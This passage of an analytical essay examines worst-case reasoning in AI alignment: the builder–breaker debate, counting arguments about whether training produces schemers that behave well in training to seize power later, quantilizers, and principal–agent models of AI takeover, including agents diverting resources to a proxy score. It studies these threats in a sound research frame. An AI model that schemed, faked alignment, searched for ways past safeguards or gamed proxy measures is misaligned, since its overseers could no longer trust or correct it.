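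Demski did not conclude that agents will wirehead, and he thought a plan that relies on wireheading would be about as hopeless as one that relies on its absence, since a breaker could ask what happens if the agent doesn't wirehead. He also thought the builder–breaker game doesn't need strict worst-case reasoning. A builder may argue that a plan will probably work, and a counterexample then matters only if it makes one of the plan's assumptions too doubtful. If the builder assumes that at least one of ten coins will land heads, the breaker can answer that all ten might land tails. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high when the stakes are extreme. With billions of coins, the builder can ignore the objection. The breaker may still argue that one improbable story suggests many others like it, and that together they are too likely to dismiss.

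### Turner's diamond

Turner objected that the method encourages researchers to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". In his example, developers start with a network that has learned by predicting and imitating data, then train it as an agent by rewarding it for approaching a diamond but not other objects. Turner conjectured that such a network may represent training processes in general but will not model its own in detail. The first rewards then strengthen whichever existing concepts led to the successful behaviour. If those include the concept of a diamond but not a model of the training process, the agent soon earns its reward by pursuing diamonds. Little error then remains for training to correct, so nothing strengthens a circuit that models the training process.

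Turner accepted that this argument might fail. But in his experience, builder–breaker arguments ended with the conclusion that basic reinforcement learning won't work, when researchers could have asked which settings lead an agent to model its feedback precisely. He suggested finding the concepts behind an imitation-trained agent's early decisions, then rewarding the agent and checking which of those concepts the reward strengthens. A developer who had to choose a scheme tomorrow would have to rely on today's probabilities, but a researcher with time can run experiments first. Without them, the researcher may give up a simple approach for a complicated one that is no better.

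Demski replied that the builder was free to make all of these arguments. If the breaker found an assumption that could be tested, the builder's next move could be to test it. He suspected that Turner had noticed a bias in how people, perhaps including Demski, played the game. They might treat counterexamples as decisive when they were only reasons to look elsewhere for a while. Turner largely agreed. He had not separated the ideal game from how he believed people usually played it, and he was criticising his own experience, which he remembered imperfectly. He also agreed that his point was mostly that experiments can settle some of the uncertainty. Demski admitted he was biased against such experiments, because he did not see how to generalise with much confidence from today's networks to highly capable ones.

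They continued to disagree about that generalisation. Demski found Turner's conjecture reasonable for smaller networks, but argued that in a large enough network, some part of the random starting state may already amount to the unwanted agent and another part to the wanted one, so training has to distinguish between them. Turner answered that training changes the network in whatever way reduces error fastest, and that early on this favours simple features over a model of the training process. He also said Demski's argument would count against every training objective, even a perfect one. Demski said he would consider the problem of deceptive agents basically solved if there were a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded agents that model their training, but as far as he knew nobody had managed to argue for one. He compared relying on experiments to looking at one side of a hill to learn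 what the land is like on the other.

Demski is right that the rules let a builder answer with probabilities, but his doubt about extrapolation makes such answers much harder to give. If no observation of present networks can lower the estimated probability of the unwanted agent in future ones, no experiment can help the builder, and the counterexample stands however improbable it really is. The breaker is extrapolating too, since nobody has found the unwanted agent inside a highly capable network. That lack of evidence matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to give up on basic reinforcement learning, though not to a worst-case theorist, who needs only the possibility.

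### An adversary or an unlucky draw

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had already distinguished between facing something that is optimising against you and drawing from a set of possibilities that happens to be mostly bad. Confusion between the two explains part of this disagreement.

A misaligned AI looking for a way past its safeguards is an adversary. If ten clever people check its plans for hidden tricks, it will probably find one that all ten miss, even though such tricks are rare among all the actions it could take. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is not an adversary, so when it might produce dangerous models, Shlegeris writes, "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all". He had confused the two situations himself only days earlier.

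A simple calculation with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose training has a 20 per cent chance of producing a misaligned model, divided equally among ten kinds, so that each kind has a 2 per cent chance. Any misaligned model has ten equally effective routes past the safeguards.

| What the developer does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Blocks nine routes, and the model tries one of the ten at random | 2% |
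| Blocks nine routes, and the model finds the tenth | 20% |
| Stops training from producing nine of the ten bad kinds | 2% |

Blocking nine routes achieves nothing against a model that can find the tenth. Removing nine bad training outcomes cuts the risk by 90 per cent, even though the tenth is still possible. (This assumes that training produces a good model whenever it would have produced one of those nine. If it draws again from everything that remains, the risk is 2/82, or about 2.4 per cent.)

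Shlegeris's contrast is slightly overstated, because SGD selects for a high training score whether or not the model is harmful. If a dangerous model scores better than a safe one, training may find it even though such models are rare. This applies to the human simulator when graders make predictable mistakes. A developer who penalises nine kinds of bad behaviour may also push training towards a tenth that isn't penalised. In these cases it is a mistake to treat training outcomes as independent draws.

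Shlegeris gives several other reasons for assuming the worst. He argues that each calls for a different answer when someone says that the case is far-fetched:

| Reason for assuming the worst | Answer to the charge |
|---|---|
| Something is optimising against you | Such actions are rare, but a powerful process is searching for them |
| Most of the possible outcomes are bad | The case is not far-fetched, and we should argue about the distribution |
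| You want a solution that works in general | The case may be unlikely, but a method that handles it should handle easier cases too |
| You want to work where effort matters most | Things will probably go better than this, but work on this case makes the most difference |
| Many unlikely things could go wrong | This one probably won't happen, but it is worth preventing along with the rest |

Cryptographers give the answer about generality when they design for an eavesdropper who reads every message, although most messages have none. For the answer about effort, Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research advances. A small advance then reduces the chance of catastrophe, *p*, in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when *p* is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when *p* is 1 or 99 per cent, so the same work does about twenty-five times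 as much good at 50 per cent as at either extreme. An optimist should therefore prepare for a worse situation than they expect, and a pessimist for a better one.

His example of an unlikely failure is a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and poisons it. He guesses that about a hundred scenarios are as plausible as that one. If they were independent and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 9.5 per cent.

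Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to focus on the possibility that they will. Demski's point about wireheaders mainly concerns the second question. He wants a plan that works whether or not agents wirehead, so he can accept that wireheading may be improbable. Turner was worried about researchers who then treat the counterexample as a prediction about what reinforcement learning produces. To defend that prediction, they would need to address how often training produces such agents.

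### Counting the models that training could find

Since nobody can yet sample the systems in question, some theorists have tried to estimate these frequencies by counting possibilities. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argued that there are "more paths to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment". A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith calls a model that does this to gain power a schemer, and sets out the counting argument in detail. Suppose that developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as gold coins or something that closely tracks them. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for all time, because any of these long-term goals gives it a reason to play along.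 There are therefore "more" schemers that earn high reward, so other things equal we should expect training to produce one.

Carlsmith does not fully trust this argument, since SGD may favour one class of models over another. He relies more on a "hazy" version, based only on the claim that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer. On this version, the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He put the probability of scheming in advanced, goal-directed models trained by ordinary methods at about 25 per cent, which he describes as a gut estimate.

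Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. The same reasoning, they argue, implies that neural networks should memorise their training data and fail on everything else. Their example is learning to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100,000,000 functions from pairs to sums. The training data contained 992 problems, and a function that fits them can give any answer to the others. A function drawn at random from those that fit the data would solve a new problem correctly about once in 19,999 attempts, but the trained networks did generalise to new problems.

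Belrose and Pope describe work in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained bad networks, which were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Their parameters were often quite close to those of good networks, but ordinary training found the good ones. A breaker could correctly say that such a bad network is possible, but it would be a mistake to expect ordinary training to produce it.

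Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour one. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising on its own is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The parody refutes one way of counting, but it doesn't support a figure that low. A bad method can still reach a correct conclusion, and a low estimate needs evidence that training disfavours schemers. Their evidence for this is brief and fairly speculative. They argue, for example, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it sees a chance to escape. Memorisation also differs from scheming because developers can detect it by testing a network on new problems, whereas a schemer would give the right answers in those tests too.

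Several commenters on the essay replied that the parody had counted the wrong things. SGD adjusts parameters, and simpler functions correspond to more parameter settings. If we count settings instead of functions, we should expect networks to generalise, but the commenters thought most of the likely goals would still be bad. One of them wrote that "you always need some kind of measure", meaning a rule for how much weight each possibility gets. Another asked what counting adds once we have such a rule. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin 1,000 times and gets 600 heads. Nearly every possible value of the bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that it is close to 0.6, because the data make values near 0.6 far more probable than the rest.

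The measure is a modelling choice, and Carlsmith shows in a footnote how much depends on it. If Bob ate out in a town with ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican one, and we don't know which cuisine he prefers, counting restaurants gives a 91 per cent chance that he ate Chinese food, but counting cuisines gives 50 per cent. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random from the whole disc.

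A commenter on that post objected that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of almost any set of possibilities unless someone built specific information into the measure. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. He suggested that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs quite reliably. This shows that a strong selection process can reliably produce a rare outcome, but not that AI training is such a process for friendly goals.

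A commenter on Christiano's *My research methodology* illustrated the choice of measure by asking whether it is strange for a bridge to fall down as soon as it is finished. Most possible designs would, but "you could win money all day betting" that real bridges won't. The commenter credited the researcher Ben Garfinkel with a similar criticism, that some arguments for AI catastrophe show that most possible AI designs of a certain kind would be dangerous without showing that developers are likely to build the dangerous ones. Another commenter replied that the comparison relies on someone being able to sketch a bridge that stands, and that nobody can yet do this for alignment. A third asked whether bridges hadn't fallen quite often for thousands of years, before engineers had exact models.

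The retort is good, because real bridges are safe only thanks to what engineers know. It also means that counting possible designs can't show whether the bridges engineers build will fall, since the proportion of designs that would fall was the same before engineers learned to build bridges as afterwards. For the addition network, counting functions predicts near-certain failure, while counting parameter settings can predict success. Neither choice is obviously unreasonable before anyone has trained a network, so the prediction of failure is an artefact of what the model counts. Cartwright's complaint therefore also applies to average-case reasoning about systems that don't exist yet.

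### Quantilizers

Demski praises the quantilizer for making very few assumptions about what a catastrophe would look like. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2015 as an alternative to an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Such a maximiser is dangerous when its utility function leaves something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that makes money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash.

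A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, for example one that weights each action by how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks an action at random from that fraction. Let γ(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding the worse actions raises the probability of those that remain by a factor of 1/*q*, so *Q*(*a*) can never exceed γ(*a*)/*q*. If *c*(*a*) is any cost that is never negative, then

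$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most the base distribution's expected cost divided by *q*. Suppose that a person would choose among a million plans with equal probability and that one of them is catastrophic, so the base risk is one in a million. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the best 10,000 plans, so the risk is one in ten thousand if the catastrophic plan is among them and zero otherwise. A maximiser would choose the catastrophic plan with certainty if a flawed utility function ranked it first.

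This rule averages over actions, using the base distribution, but takes the worst case over costs, so the developer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful or why. *When to use quantilization* explains why no other strategy has a better guarantee. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as under the base distribution, an adversary can put all the cost on that action and exceed the bound. Among the strategies that respect this limit, the quantilizer gets the most expected utility.

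The guarantee still depends on the base distribution being safe, which is hard to establish by measurement. To be 95 per cent confident that the base risk is below one in a million, a developer would need to observe about three million independent actions without a catastrophe. The guarantee also requires that costs are never negative. *When to use quantilization* considers hidden effects that can be arbitrarily good or bad. People's ordinary actions might be safe on average only because large benefits offset large harms, and a quantilizer could keep the harms while discarding the benefits. In that setting, only plain imitation of the base distribution (*q* = 1) has any guarantee.

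MIRI also warned that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a catastrophe takes three steps, and a person would take each one independently with probability 0.01. The base risk is 0.01³, or one in a million. If each step has the highest expected utility when it is available, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 takes all three with certainty. Choosing a whole plan at once would restore the bound, but the developer would need a trusted distribution over whole plans.

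In practice, the base distribution would probably be a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a closely related safeguard that penalises an agent for departing from such a model. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator has too little evidence to rule out actions that the people it learned from would never take, and an agent seeking reward can exploit this. If the imitator gives such an action a one in ten thousand chance, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may take it one time in a hundred. Adding training data reduces this problem extremely slowly, because simple but unprecedented events keep occurring. When Cohen and colleagues trained a language model with this kind of penalty, it exploited the imitator's uncertainty, and the results were bad but not catastrophic. They proposed an imitator that asks for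 help when it is uncertain, but had no practical way to test it.

Even with a perfect base distribution, the guarantee weakens as the agent becomes more useful. To reliably get a plan as good as the best in a million human attempts, a developer would have to set *q* to one in a million. If the base risk is also one in a million, the bound on the risk is 1, which is no protection. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Taylor's work and predicts that limiting how strongly an agent optimises would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard. By Christiano's standard, a quantilizer that lost this much performance would fail because it would not be competitive, even if every assumption behind its guarantee held.

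## Principal–agent economics applied to AI takeover

A model used to argue about what will probably happen needs to resemble the real case, though a breaker's model does not. In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson used economic models of delegation to argue that a well-known account of AI catastrophe was implausible. His critics replied that the assumptions in those models ruled out the danger from the start.

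### Where an agent's rent comes from

In a principal–agent model, a principal delegates a task to an agent who has different interests and whose information or actions are partly hidden from her. Different interests alone are not enough to cause trouble, because a principal who knows everything the agent knows can in theory write a contract that makes the agent serve her interests (*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, 2026).

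Suppose that success is worth 100 to the principal. Effort costs the agent 10 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. The principal can see whether the task succeeded but not whether the agent tried, and she cannot fine it for failing. She therefore offers a bonus *b* for success. The agent expects 0.8*b* − 10 if it makes the effort and 0.4*b* if it doesn't, so it will make the effort only if

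$$0.8b - 10 \ge 0.4b, \quad\text{or}\quad b \ge 25.$$

With a bonus of 25, the agent's expected pay is 0.8 × 25 = 20, which is 10 more than its effort costs. Economists call this surplus an agency rent. The principal is willing to pay it because she keeps 80 − 20 = 60 on average, compared with 40 if she offers no bonus and the agent makes no effort.

Now suppose she can charge the agent a fee of 10 before it starts. The agent pays the fee whether or not it works hard, so it has the same reason to work hard as before. Its expected gain is now 20 − 10 − 10 = 0. The principal gets 70, the same as if she could watch the agent and pay it 10 for its effort.

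### Hanson's objection to Christiano

Christiano described two ways in which AI might gradually take control from people. AI systems could become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or a low number of complaints to the police, at the expense of what people want. Training could also produce systems that seek influence, and these might eventually seize control quite suddenly. Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, read this as a claim about agency, in which Christiano feared that more capable AIs would extract so much rent, and serve people so badly, that people would end up worse off than before.

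Hanson knew of nothing in the economic literature to support this. He argued that if we do twice as much through agents, we plausibly lose about twice as much to agency problems and still come out ahead. Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, including noisy information about results, impatience, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate, but they have not found that smarter agents are more troublesome, other things equal. The standard models already assume perfectly rational, in effect infinitely smart, agents, and the agents' rents are usually modest. Hanson suspected that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help to run a kingdom is better off with more capable advisers, and he put the burden of argument on anyone who thinks AI is radically different.

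Christiano pointed out in reply that the standard models also assume a perfectly rational principal. He expected a principal who reasons less well than her agent to have much the same problems as one who has less information. He also thought Hanson's child monarch would suffer when the king next door got smarter advisers, because competition would force the child to hand over more and more decisions that it could not understand. Hanson answered that some models do combine a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that they don't show huge extra rents. When a commenter asked which models he meant, he linked to a Google Scholar search for "principal agent".

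### What the models leave out

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched extensively and spoke with several contract theorists for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), but found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists could certainly model a limited principal, but had mostly asked questions that called for a limited agent.

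Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario implied extremely high rents, and he said it did not. He thought ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, and humans would no longer be the only superpower. People would still be better off in absolute terms unless there was a conflict, much as a rising China makes Americans richer unless the two countries fight. But humans would lose their share of influence over the future, which Christiano thinks they care about as well as their wealth. Hanson had therefore attacked a claim Christiano did not hold, although they considered Hanson's reading reasonable given how Christiano had first put it.

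Christiano argues that the worst harm comes after the delegated task is over. For example, an employee might save her wages, buy a gun and shoot her employer, but economists would not count the murder as an agency rent. Principal–agent models can help estimate how many resources AI systems might accumulate, but they do not cover what the systems would do with those resources.

In the older scenarios of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI does harm during the task itself by finding an action that its designers never considered. Carlier and Davidson cite computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of people asking a machine to make the oceans less acidic. The machine develops a catalyst that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Nearly all principal–agent models exclude such unforeseen actions because they assume that the principal knows every action open to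 the agent.

Suppose the agent in the example above has another option, unknown to the principal, that costs it 1, always succeeds and does 1,000 of damage. With a bonus of 25, the agent gains 24 from this option and only 10 from honest effort. It therefore takes the damaging option, and the principal ends up with 100 − 25 − 1,000 = −925. Carlier and Davidson say that scenarios like this imply very high agency rents, but that is true only if "rent" means the principal's loss, since the agent gains just 24.

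The economist Daniel Garrett said that anyone could easily write down a model in which the agent can take a damaging action that the principal is unaware of, and that this may be why economists have paid such models little attention. The disaster follows directly from those assumptions. People disagree about whether a real AI system will have such an action, and we can't settle that by working through the model.

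Most of the literature also assumes that courts will enforce contracts. Stuart Armstrong argued in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019) that without institutions able to punish agents, most of the literature becomes irrelevant. Carlier and Davidson gave this objection less weight, because they found the assumption plausible for AIs about as smart as people and expected people to stop using AIs that could not be held to a contract. But an AI that behaves well until it is powerful would give nobody a reason to stop using it. Another reader suggested that the "contract" is a metaphor for setting the AI's motivation, in which case enforcement is automatic. This assumes that developers can give an AI the motivation they intend, which is the problem alignment research is trying to solve.

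Carlier and Davidson originally wrote that agents will get some rent when interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked why, because he expected agents to bid against each other until no rent was left and had found a standard model with both features and no rent. Carlier and Davidson changed "will" to "could" and replied that eliminating rents entirely would take nearly perfect competition.

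The worked example suggests instead that the rent comes from the principal's inability to fine the agent or charge it in advance. If she can charge a fee, even a single agent gets no rent. Otherwise, competition between identical agents does not remove the rent, because an agent that offered to work for a bonus below 25 would have no reason to make the effort. *Providing Certainty* (2026) confirms that in the standard model an agent without protection from fines and upfront fees gets no rent, because the principal can lower its pay by the same amount whatever the result. It also presents a model in which the agent chooses when to invest and rents survive without this protection. The size of AI rents would therefore depend on details such as what an AI owns and what its developer can take away. Carlier and Davidson knew of no research on this in 2020.

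### When the complaint about assumptions succeeds

Carlier and Davidson also argued more generally that the models are brittle. They quoted a textbook saying that economists can derive "very few general results" about the best form of contract, and concluded that findings from one setting may not carry over to another. Hanson dismissed this objection, writing that thousands of critics say economic theory rests on doubtful assumptions and that its conclusions are sensitive to them, and that the same could be said of any theory in any field. He added that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, so if models that left this out had failed to explain real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to build better ones.

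The worked example shows where he is right. Each row of the table changes the original example in one respect:

| Assumption | Principal's expected result | Agent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 10 |
| The principal can charge a fee in advance | 70 | 0 |
| The chance of success without effort is 0.6 | 60 | 0 |
| The agent has a damaging option that the principal doesn't know about | −925 | 24 |
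| The agent has the same option and the principal knows | 40 | 0 |

(In the third row, effort would require a bonus of 50, so the principal does better to offer none. In the last row, she offers no bonus because almost any bonus would tempt the agent to do the damage.)

The rent is sensitive to assumptions, since it disappears in three of the four variations. But the principal still does reasonably well in all three, so the model's brittleness alone is no reason to expect a catastrophe. Hanson's rejoinder therefore works against a critic who objects only that the model is brittle, but not against one who shows that its conclusion depends on an assumption the AI case may well violate. One such assumption is that the principal knows all of the agent's options. In Musgrave's terms, this is a domain assumption, and the scenarios of Bostrom and Yudkowsky lie outside the domain.

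This removes Hanson's evidence but adds none for the other side. The −925 is not a reason to worry more about AI, because it comes from a figure of 1,000 that I could as easily have set at 5.

Hanson has better evidence in the long history of people delegating to others cleverer than themselves, usually without ruin. That history includes many cases of unawareness, though the agents were all human and mostly subject to the law. Hanson advised Carlier and Davidson to look for past situations as strange as those they imagined. They suggested military security, since guards have sometimes killed the kings they were meant to protect. A historian could study how often this happened and under what conditions, which would at least provide evidence about real agents.

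### Language models as agents

By 2026, economists and computer scientists were applying principal–agent models directly to AI systems built on language models. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that scheming is a rational response to imperfect monitoring when an AI's goals conflict with its principal's. They defend the assumption that the agent is rational by arguing that developers train language-model agents to optimise objective functions. But a network trained to score well need not consistently pursue the score or anything else, which weakens this defence. They admit that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to enter a contract, and they report no measurements of their own.

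In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) drop two of the assumptions that look least realistic for AI. Their designer doesn't know what the agent wants or which actions it can take. She does know every action that any agent might take, so Russell's catalyst could not surprise her. They also assume that the agent has coherent preferences and that the designer can commit to rules in advance. Whether testing a model before release helps her depends on whether more capable models are more or less biased, which they assume and do not measure.

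Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, puts numbers into a model. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents whose objectives include both profit and a "proxy score", which they can raise by, for example, passing a test without solving the problem. The owner knows this but cannot control how the agent uses the capacity. As agents divert more of it to the proxy score, firms want fewer workers, wages fall and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable, which discourages further diversion. But diversion also raises the risk of an economy-wide loss. Because that loss would reduce profits but not the proxy score, the risk makes diversion more attractive. Pinter asked leading language models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers imply little diversion. The exercise resembles calibration, but it uses language models' guesses about how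 often AI agents divert resources instead of measurements. Pinter calls it exploratory.

Other researchers have measured parts of their models, though not always the doubtful parts. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) study an agent that secretly chooses which language model to use and how much text it may generate while reasoning. They measured how accuracy rises with that text budget on two sets of test questions, but they did not test the model's assumption that an AI agent would choose the budget that maximises its own payoff. An accurate curve does not make that assumption more realistic, just as a well-measured rate of skill loss does not make the assumptions in Pissarides's model more realistic.

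*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested the assumption itself with a game in which a language model can keep a sure reward of 0.35, or give it up, along with a further *k*, to reveal a danger that threatens another player. If it reveals the danger, it receives a share *α* of a team reward worth 1. A self-interested player should therefore help only when *α* is greater than 0.35 + *k*. Malenfant scripted the other player's behaviour and collected 3,015 decisions from each model.

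GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched very close to the predicted point, with average errors of 0.013 to 0.030. Claude Fable 5 hardly switched. It helped in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where helping left it worse off, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Even Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3 per cent of such decisions. The self-interested agent of the textbooks therefore describes some language models well and others poorly, and how well it describes a single model may also vary. When Malenfant let the models play the whole game without scripted partners, Fable 5 sought the information in 55.6 per cent of cases when it was free and in only 5.6 per cent when it cost 0.15.

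These results involve small stakes and payoffs stated in the prompt, so they provide little evidence about takeover. But they show that researchers can measure an agent's response to incentives instead of assuming it. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran a cruder test, with 240 runs on 60 tasks, and found that adding incentive language to the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Giving the models more resources on the hardest tasks raised the success rate from 60 to 100 per cent, but motivation may not explain the increase.

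Some papers drop the assumption that the agent is self-interested. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) treats the AI as carrying out a specification, with no utility of its own and no choice of effort. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved, and that incentive pay cannot fix this because there is no conflict of interest. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, also doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems whose decisions are fast and hard to interpret. Dropping self-interest avoids an unrealistic assumption about motives, but it also rules out the economists' main remedy, which is to change what the agent is paid.

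Neither approach deals with actions the principal has never thought of. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that future work could borrow from economists who already design contracts for the worst case, and look for rules that work whatever an AI agent turns out to be able to do.

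## Robust contracts: worst-case design inside economics

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules for auctions, contracts and other institutions whose participants have private information and their own interests. Unrealistic assumptions are a particular problem here, because some of the field's best-known designs work only if the assumptions are exactly right. Since the 2000s, a growing number of theorists have responded by designing for the worst case.

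### The Wilson doctrine

Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, describes an auction with two buyers. Each knows what the object is worth to her, a number between 0 and 1. Half the time the two values are independent, and half the time they are identical. The seller asks both buyers for their values and charges the higher bidder the amount she reports. Each buyer must also accept a side bet, which pays her 1 if the two reports match and costs her 1 if they differ. An honest buyer wins this bet as often as she loses it, so she is willing to take part. A buyer who lies is certain to lose the bet, and that loss outweighs anything she could save on the price. The seller therefore collects the object's full value.

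This works only if both buyers put the chance of a match at one half. A buyer who put it at 40 per cent would expect to lose 0.2 on the bet and would stay away. The economists who discovered such auctions did not seriously recommend them. Carroll thinks the auctions' lasting use has been to show theorists that models of this kind go wrong without further restrictions.

In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson criticised game theory for assuming that details such as one trader's beliefs about another are common knowledge, and he expected progress to come from weakening such assumptions. Economists now use "Wilson doctrine" for the broader principle that a mechanism should not depend on details its designer cannot know. Wilson told Carroll that he agreed with the spirit of the doctrine but was surprised to get the credit for it.

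The doctrine rules out some designs but gives no way to choose among the rest. In 1972 Leonid Hurwicz, a founder of the field, suggested that a designer without probabilities might use the worst-case rule. In *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, a lecture on the field's history, Brooks (2026) says that economists largely ignored this idea for three decades and are "still struggling to justify" the rule. Designing for the worst case also doesn't guarantee a simple design. Carroll mentions software licences, which lawyers make robust by listing every contingency they can imagine.

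### Carroll's guarantee

In standard theory, a principal should pay most for the results that best indicate effort. She therefore needs to know how likely each result is at each level of effort. Real contracts rarely look like this, and many pay a share of output. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, showed that such a contract can be the best choice for a principal who knows very little.

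In the simplest version, the principal knows one action that the agent can take, with expected output *y* and cost *c*. The agent may also have any other actions, and she assigns no probabilities to them. She sees the output but not the action, and she cannot pay the agent less than zero.

Suppose she pays a share *a* of output. The agent can earn *ay* − *c* from the known action, so it will choose another action only if that pays at least as much. If the other action has expected output *x* and cost *k*, then *ax* − *k* ≥ *ay* − *c*. Costs are never negative, so *ax* ≥ *ay* − *c*, and dividing by *a* gives *x* ≥ *y* − *c*/*a*. The principal keeps the remaining share of *x*, so whatever the agent does she expects at least

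$$(1-a)\left(y-\frac{c}{a}\right) = y + c - ay - \frac{c}{a}.$$

A larger share costs her more but also rules out more of the agent's bad options. The expression is highest when *a* = √(*c*/*y*), where it equals (√*y* − √*c*)².

If *y* is 100 and *c* is 25, the best share is one half and the guarantee is 25. The known action earns the agent 50 − 25 = 25. In the worst case, the agent also has a free action with an expected output of 50, or slightly more, which pays the agent the same and leaves the principal with 25.

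| Share paid | Agent earns at least | Expected output is at least | Principal's guarantee | Principal's result if the agent takes the known action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 0.40 | 15 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 60 |
| 0.50 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.60 | 35 | 58.3 | 23.3 | 40 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 68.8 | 13.8 | 20 |

The guarantee is expensive. If the principal knew that the agent's only alternative was to do nothing, she could pay a quarter of output and keep 75. By paying half, she gives up 25 in that case to protect herself against actions the agent may not have.

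Other kinds of contract also come with guarantees, but none has a better one. Suppose that output can be 0, 100 or 200, and that the known action produces these with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The principal offers a bonus of 150 for an output of 200 and nothing otherwise. The known action earns the agent 150/4 − 25 = 12.5. A free action that produces 200 with probability 1/12, and otherwise nothing, earns the agent the same amount but leaves the principal with only 50/12, or about 4.2. If she also pays 75 for an output of 100, the contract becomes a flat three-quarters share, and her guarantee rises to 16.7. She promises to pay more, but the agent now earns so much from the known action that it will no longer switch to one that produces very little. Lowering the share to one half raises the guarantee to 25.

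Carroll's proof makes this change to an arbitrary contract. The principal knows only that the agent's expected pay will be at least what it would earn, after costs, from the known action. In the worst case, the agent produces the mix of outputs that provides this pay and leaves her with the least. On a graph of pay against output, that mix normally lies on a straight line that touches the contract from above. No payment can lie above the line, because otherwise some other mix would leave her with even less. If she adopts the line as her contract, she raises some payments and lowers none, so the agent's minimum earnings cannot fall. Along the line, what she keeps rises with the agent's pay, so her guarantee cannot fall either. She can then drop any fixed payment, because it does not affect the agent's choice of action.

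The argument requires that both parties care only about expected money and that the limit on payments holds. Without that limit, the principal could charge the agent a fee of 75 in advance and let it keep all the output, which would guarantee her 75 instead of 25. The set of possible unknown actions must also include the bad mix for every contract.

The principal also needs a limit on how much harm the agent can do. Carroll sets the lowest possible output at zero as a normalisation, but the guarantee depends on the real minimum. Suppose the agent could do 1,000 of damage, like the agent with the hidden option in the earlier example. With output measured from −1,000, the same formula gives a best share of about 0.15 and a guarantee of (√1,100 − √25)² − 1,000, or about −207, so the principal would do better not to hire the agent. Carroll also says that the model does not suit cases where the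 agent could gain a great deal from bad actions, such as stealing the output. These contracts alone would therefore not make it safe to employ an AI agent that could cause a catastrophe.

### Changing the uncertainty set

Carroll expected critics to object that the model "unrealistically allows the agent to produce large amounts of output for free". Each row of this table changes what the principal knows or may do in the example with *y* = 100 and *c* = 25:

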